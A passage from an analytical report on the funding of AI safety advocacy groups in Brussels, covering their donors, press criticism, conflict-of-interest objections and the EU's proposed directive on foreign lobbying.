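| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 38% | Company, owner not given |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 19% | Charity that passes on other people's money |
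| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18% | American AI safety group |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 14% | Foundation, founder and country not given |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 8% | American foundation |

DALHAP Investments gave more than a third of the budget, but the entry doesn't identify its owner or country, or explain why it supports AI policy work. The register's rules require a registrant to name its funders, but not to give these details about them.

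The Silicon Valley Community Foundation is a Californian charity that manages money for many donors, largely through donor-advised funds. A donor pays into a fund, takes the tax deduction immediately, and later recommends which organisations should get grants. The charity makes the payment, so its name goes into the register. The Intercept (2025), in an article about a pro-Israel lobby group, quotes a charity researcher who calls these funds "a way to rinse your name off of any kind of donation". Donors also use them for other reasons, such as tax planning, and nothing in The Future Society's entry suggests that anyone was trying to avoid scrutiny.

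Money can also pass through several of these organisations in turn. Impala, a website that compiles data on American grants, lists $14.7 million from the Future of Life Institute to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Some of the €377,000 could have originally come from the institute, which would then account for up to 37% of The Future Society's budget. However, the foundation also handles many other donors' money, so this is uncertain.

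It is also unclear how much of the budget is American. The three donors that are certainly American gave 45% of it. DALHAP and Laidir, whose countries the entry doesn't list, gave another 51%, so the American share could be anywhere from 45% to nearly all.

The Future Society also says in its entry that companies and law firms are among the sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable. Each sponsor pays about 1% of the group's budget, or roughly €20,000, and together they provide 10 to 12.5% of its yearly revenue. The group doesn't have to name sponsors who give that little, so readers can't check whether any of them are AI companies. The sponsors' share doesn't quite fit the rest of the entry, because the five named donors already cover 96% of the budget. Some of the five may also be sponsors, or the sponsors' share may describe a typical year rather than 2023.

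### The Future of Life Institute's money

In the Bundestag's lobby register, the Future of Life Institute declared €38.5 million in donations for 2025. Almost all of it, about €38.46 million, came from the Lightcone Foundation. All other donors together gave between €20,000 and €40,000.

However, the Future of Life Institute gave Lightcone $162.6 million to establish it, according to Kindora, another website that compiles American grant data. Kindora also lists Max Tegmark, the institute's president, as the foundation's leader. The main "donation" the institute received in 2025 therefore consisted mostly of its own savings.

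The same is probably true of much of the €20.3 million it declared for 2024. The institute reported on an earlier version of its finance page that it raised only $85,000 from individual and new donors that year and covered the rest of its spending from its endowment. The 90% rise in declared donations from 2024 to 2025 would then reflect a larger withdrawal from the endowment rather than more successful fundraising. The German register's figures for both years are correct, but misleading on their own.

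Most of the savings seem to come from a single gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born Canadian programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative American think tank. The institute may have received a different sum when it sold the coins, since cryptocurrency prices change quickly. On its current *Finances* page, the institute calls Buterin its largest donor "by far", describes the gift as unconditional, and says he has no role in its decisions.

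Two other donors appear often in press coverage. Elon Musk paid for the institute's first academic research grant programme, shortly after the institute was founded in 2014. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, has given money and has sat on the board from the start. On the earlier version of its finance page, the institute said that donors do not influence its positions "with the exception of" Tallinn. It now says instead that he is one of five directors who make decisions, and that the same conflict-of-interest rules apply to all of them.

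The Future of Life Institute's endowment protects it from pressure by current donors, because none of them can threaten to withdraw much. The institute also doesn't have to persuade many people to keep paying for its work, so it could carry on for years after adopting unpopular positions that might cost a membership organisation its income.

The institute is itself a large funder. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million (58%) on grants to other charitable organisations and $5 million on its own staff. It refuses donations from governments, Big Tech and companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, and names Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples.

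### Open Philanthropy and the European funders

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the American funder that attracts the most press attention. Its main donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort.

Open Philanthropy's visible role in funding the two groups above is small. It lists four general grants to the Future of Life Institute between 2017 and 2020, worth $626,000 in total, while the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for the movement, puts the total over the years at $1.9 million. All four listed grants predate the institute's Brussels office, which opened in mid-2021, and none was specifically for EU work. Open Philanthropy is not among The Future Society's named donors for 2023. The unnamed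 donors gave about €70,000 in total, so Open Philanthropy could have given more than that only through an intermediary.

Open Philanthropy has been one of the main funders of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. The group's Markus Anderljung helped lead the drafting of the code of practice.

The Centre for Future Generations is the clearest example of a group with mainly European funders. *Think tanks in Brussels* (Blum, 2026), a paper for the French government's planning office, found that two Dutch foundations provide most of its money, but does not name them. Having European funders does not necessarily make a group's funding more diverse. Blum ranked Brussels think tanks by the number and variety of their funders and put the Centre for Future Generations sixteenth, with three funders, all of the same type. Bruegel, an economics think tank, came first with 60.

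### The press coverage since 2022

In late 2022, soon after Musk bought Twitter, Politico published an article about the "Musk-backed lobbyists" of the Future of Life Institute. NEWS.am, an Armenian news site, published a detailed summary. Politico described an effective team of three that had shaped some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act, with Google and Microsoft often on the losing side. It also raised concerns about the group's ties to effective altruism and about whether Musk's conduct might make lawmakers nervous about meeting the group.

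The people Politico quoted were fairly friendly to the institute. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right MEP Axel Voss, called it "rather pragmatic" and praised its legal and technical knowledge, though he found it "sometimes a bit too worried about technology". Mark Brakel, who ran the institute's European policy work, argued that AI safety failures had already happened, citing plane crashes in which pilots could not overrule an autopilot.

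The label "Musk-backed" was accurate but misleading, because Musk had paid for research grants years earlier, while Buterin's much larger gift had arrived the year before the article. The summary names Musk, Buterin and Tallinn as backers but gives no example of any donor asking the institute to take a position on the AI Act.

The most influential article on the subject covers Washington rather than Brussels. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published in Politico, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit it had helped to create, and in 2022 set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows.

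Bordelon also described grants to think tanks that advise Congress. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million in 2021. The RAND Corporation received more than $15 million in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. RAND and the Georgetown centre both said their funder had no say over their conclusions.

Three of the four objections to the safety groups in Brussels already appear in that article; only the one about foreign money is missing. The article gives much more detailed evidence than the European coverage. It names the offices where fellows worked, lists grant sums and describes an email in which a RAND researcher sent a confidential licensing proposal to people outside RAND. Bordelon later also covered the opposing campaign by companies such as IBM and Meta.

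In October 2025 the Dutch investigative outlet Follow the Money published an investigation into the funding of think tanks that work on EU policy. According to a summary by The Good Lobby (2025), at least €115 million of about €350 million in funding came from American sources, more than from any other country. The reporters counted both philanthropists and companies, according to Follow the Money's podcast *The hidden U.S. influence on Europe's policymaking*. Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than €7 million on leading Brussels think tanks in 2023.

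This study contains little about AI safety groups, although people could easily cite it against them. The Good Lobby's summary names the World Resources Institute, the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council as the think tanks most dependent on American money, and none of them is an AI safety group. The Future Society's entire 2023 budget was less than 2% of the €115 million.

Blum also thinks the total is misleading about Brussels. He attributes much of it to large American think tanks, some of which have no permanent office in the city. For 21 think tanks that deal mainly with European issues, he found about €4 million a year from American sources. That is a minimum, because many think tanks don't publish what each donor gives, so the real gap between the two estimates is smaller than it looks. Americans were still the largest group of funders in his sample, giving at least four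 times as much as French funders, and Google was the largest private donor, at around €1 million a year. Blum's paper recommends more French money for think tanks, and a finding that France is falling behind supports that recommendation.

The most recent article on the list, *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?* (Bertuzzi, 2026), is about staff, not donations. In this comment for the subscription news service MLex, Bertuzzi wrote on 25 March that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism. He argued that the movement's focus on catastrophe was gaining influence and could affect how the EU regulates AI companies. The public summary gives no names or numbers and doesn't define a "link".

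### Foreign money in EU lawmaking

The objection is that people who neither vote in the EU nor live under its laws are paying to change them. The Future Society and the Future of Life Institute are both American organisations, and almost all the institute's declared income for 2025 came from an American foundation. Blum adds a general concern that relying on one source of funding gives that source more leverage. This applies to the institute, but the foundation and the institute have the same president, so it is hard to see how one would pressure the other.

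The donors are also less often American than the organisations. Tallinn is an EU citizen, and Buterin is Canadian. A rule against foreign money would treat a gift from Tallinn differently if he gave it through an American charity rather than directly, which would make little sense.

Safety groups can reply that their critics take American money too. The digital-rights network EDRi has received grants from the Open Society Foundations, the American network that George Soros founded. The Distributed AI Research Institute, an American organisation that studies present harms from AI, received $1.25 million from an American foundation in April 2025 (Ford Foundation, *General Support*, 2025). Large American foundations have supported so much of European civil society that the Open Society Foundations' retreat is now a problem for it. According to Blum, their spending in Europe and Central Asia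 was set to fall from $209 million in 2022 to $83 million in 2024.

This reply shows that the objection applies to more than the safety groups, but the objection may still be right. Someone who dislikes foreign funding in general can consistently object to all of it.

A better reply is that the donors' nationality doesn't predict what the groups ask for. The US government has pressed the EU to weaken its digital rules, while the American-funded safety groups have asked it to tighten the rules on general-purpose models. Money from a foreign government would be more serious, because a state with its own interest in EU law would be paying organisations to argue for its position. The Brussels Times' *US to bankroll far-right think tanks in Europe against digital laws* summarises a February 2026 *Financial Times* report that the US State Department planned to fund think tanks and charities in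 Europe that share the Trump administration's politics.

Foreign funding therefore justifies asking a group for disclosure, but it is a weak reason to ignore the group's arguments. The critics have a point about disclosure, since The Future Society followed the rules and a reader still can't identify the people behind more than half of its money.

### Donors' stakes in AI companies

Some funders of AI safety work have also invested in AI developers. Bordelon reports that Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute's donor and director, led that round. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy official, sat on Anthropic's board at the time of Bordelon's article.

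These ties matter because strict rules can help the companies that already lead a market. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies could cope with a licensing system for advanced AI, and that such a system would entrench existing monopolies. A donor who owned part of one of those companies could gain from a safety campaign, even if the donor sincerely worried about the risks.

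Open Philanthropy rejected this. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the 2017 payment to OpenAI was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. He also argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and help smaller developers, who would be exempt. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic into his philanthropy.

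Moskovitz's promise removes most of his personal motive, but some conflict of interest remains. If Anthropic becomes more valuable, his foundation has more to give away, so the groups that depend on it have an indirect interest in the company's success.

The safety groups' main defence in Brussels is that they have often opposed the labs. The Future of Life Institute's declared aims in Germany support this. In 2024 it said it wanted the AI Act to regulate general-purpose models (Bundestag, *EU-KI-Gesetz*, 2024). Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied against high-risk duties for those models. A year later, according to the Bundestag's register, the institute wanted the code of practice to require testing by qualified, independent third parties, while industry resisted outside evaluation.

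This is good evidence that the institute was not working for those three companies. They would probably have welcomed the rules if they had expected them to keep out competitors. The Act also protects large companies less than a licensing system would, because developers below the computing threshold do not face the most expensive duties.

The defence is weaker for Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn invested. Anthropic has called for tighter AI regulation in the United States, so a group can oppose "the labs" in general without being at odds with it. A better test would be whether any safety group dropped or softened a demand that would have hurt Anthropic in particular, but nobody seems to have published such a case from Brussels. The Future of Life Institute's refusal of Anthropic's money is some evidence of independence, but it covers donations from the company and not from its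 shareholders.

### Attention to present harms

Many researchers who study discrimination, surveillance and misinformation think that talk of catastrophe crowds out their subjects. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Bordelon that Congress gives technology so little attention that it may get only one chance to pass a law before moving on. If that law dealt only with catastrophic risk, he argued, other harms would go unaddressed.

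This argument doesn't fit the EU well. EU institutions worked on the AI Act for more than three years, and the law covers both kinds of harm. Its bans and high-risk rules deal mainly with present uses, and the Commission had proposed most of them before the safety groups became prominent. Parliament kept these rules when it added the duties for general-purpose models.

The code of practice gives better evidence to critics who expected catastrophic risks to push out discrimination. Large-scale discrimination dropped off the compulsory list of risks, while the four severe risks stayed on it.

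But the surviving papers show Google and Microsoft asking for that change, and there is no sign that a safety group did. The safety groups may have contributed indirectly, by making severe risks seem like the natural subject of the chapter. Showing that would require evidence from the drafters about why they chose the four risks.

The Future of Life Institute's demands were also broader than the objection suggests. NEWS.am describes the institute's campaign to widen the Act's ban on manipulative AI, which in the Commission's draft covered only "subliminal" techniques. The institute also signed the Avaaz letter defending compulsory fundamental-rights assessments. RAND's spokesperson similarly told Bordelon that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI.

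Safety groups and their critics disagree about the evidence, and knowing who funds each side doesn't show which risks deserve more attention. Venkatasubramanian wanted to know how likely the catastrophes are and what the claims about them are based on, and called the worry "speculative science fiction". Safety groups reply that waiting for certainty would be reckless if the harm could be irreversible.

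### Links between safety groups and officials

The concern about officials is that regulators who belong to the same movement as a lobby group may share its assumptions without noticing, even without a donation or meeting. Bertuzzi presents the choice at the AI Office as between effective altruism and a tradition of AI ethics that focuses on human rights. The office has a lot of discretion over which risks to pursue first.

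In Washington, Bordelon could show a financial link, because Open Philanthropy funded the fellows' salaries. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, an American watchdog, called this a conflict of interest and said that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy, doesn't select people for their views on long-term risk, and doesn't direct fellows to particular offices. His first claim is a little hard to reconcile with a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said it valued ideological diversity.

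Bertuzzi's summary contains no similar claim about salaries. A "link" to effective altruism could mean a former job at an organisation that the movement funds, or just attendance at a conference. It is difficult to say how serious the problem is without knowing how many officials have each kind of link.

There is also an innocent explanation. The AI Act requires the AI Office to supervise models with systemic risk, so the office needs people who can test whether a model helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Effective altruist funders paid for much of the early research on these questions, so many qualified candidates probably have some connection to those funders. Bordelon found that supporters and critics agreed the Washington network had grown because the government had too few technical experts of its own.

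That explains how the officials came to work there, but not whether their background affects their decisions. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so Bertuzzi's concern would look justified if the safety unit regularly examined weapons risks but neglected rights. If it examined both, the staff's social circles would matter much less. The Transparency Register has no evidence on this because it records lobbyists and their meetings, not officials' earlier jobs or friendships.

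Officials also have links to industry. For example, the MEP on the Digital Omnibus had worked for Meta. In both cases, officials should declare relevant past employers and funders, and stay out of decisions that affect them.

### Does industry's larger spending answer the objections?

Defenders of the safety groups often point out that industry spends far more. This is true of lobbying, where the technology industry declares at least 155 times what the three main safety groups probably spend. The gap is a convincing answer to the claim that philanthropists are buying EU law while companies stay out of it.

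Industry's spending is a much weaker answer to the other objections. If Tallinn's stake in Anthropic creates a conflict of interest, Google's lobbying budget doesn't remove it. Meta's spending of €10 million doesn't make it easier to identify an unnamed donor to The Future Society. Industry's spending also has no bearing on whether catastrophic risks deserve the attention they get.

The gap is also narrower in funding for other organisations. The Future of Life Institute gave away $26.7 million in 2025. Google gave around €1 million a year to the think tanks in Blum's sample, and the three companies in Follow the Money's study gave a little over €7 million. The comparison is very rough because the institute's figure is worldwide, while the other two cover only organisations active in EU policy. The institute's European grants may well be smaller than the companies'. Still, the 155 to 1 ratio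 of industry to philanthropic spending does not necessarily hold for every kind of influence.

A small budget also doesn't prove that a group has little influence. Politico's 2022 article was news because three people had beaten Google and Microsoft on several points. Safety groups can't easily cite such results to donors as proof of effectiveness while telling critics that they are too small to matter.

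The comparison is most useful as an argument for equal treatment. If the public should know who is behind DALHAP Investments, it should also know which companies provide most of a trade association's income. The register does not require disclosure of either.

### The directive on lobbying for foreign governments

The Commission proposed a directive on foreign lobbying in December 2023, as part of a package on defending democracy, but it would do little about private philanthropy. It would make organisations register when they lobby in the EU on behalf of a country outside the EU and the European Economic Area.

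The directive would apply only if a government is behind the lobbying. A private foundation or company would count as a foreign sponsor only if its actions could be attributed to a government, for example because the government controls it or gives it instructions. The internal market committee's report, European Parliament (2025), states that the directive wouldn't impose duties on organisations "merely because they receive funding from abroad". It also says that core funding doesn't count as payment for lobbying if the organisation would have received it anyway.

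Under these rules, the Future of Life Institute wouldn't have to register because of money from Lightcone, Open Philanthropy or Buterin. Google's lobbying would also fall outside the directive unless the company was acting for the US government. A think tank that took State Department money to campaign against an EU law would probably have to register. If the State Department gave it a general grant with no lobbying attached, the think tank might not have to, even if it published the same arguments.

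Lawmakers kept the directive's scope narrow partly so that it would not resemble "foreign agent" laws, which some governments use to stigmatise charities that receive money from abroad. BCSDN, a network of civil society organisations in the Balkans, accepts that the directive excludes general foreign funding, but reports fears among European groups that vague terms, including "third-country sponsor", could still let national governments misuse the law. By contrast, *Transparence à Bruxelles* (2026), an opinion piece in Atlantico, argues that the exemptions should be removed because they let foreign influence continue unseen.

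Parliament adopted its position on 27 November 2025 by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions (European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation* (2025)). The member states agreed theirs on 2 December 2026 (Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026)), and Parliament and the Council will negotiate next.

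The Council's version keeps the focus on foreign governments, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026). Organisations would register in the country where they are established, and an EU computer system would link the national registers. Member states could add stricter rules, as long as these didn't arbitrarily restrict particular organisations. A national government might therefore try to extend disclosure to private foreign donors, whom the directive itself would not cover.
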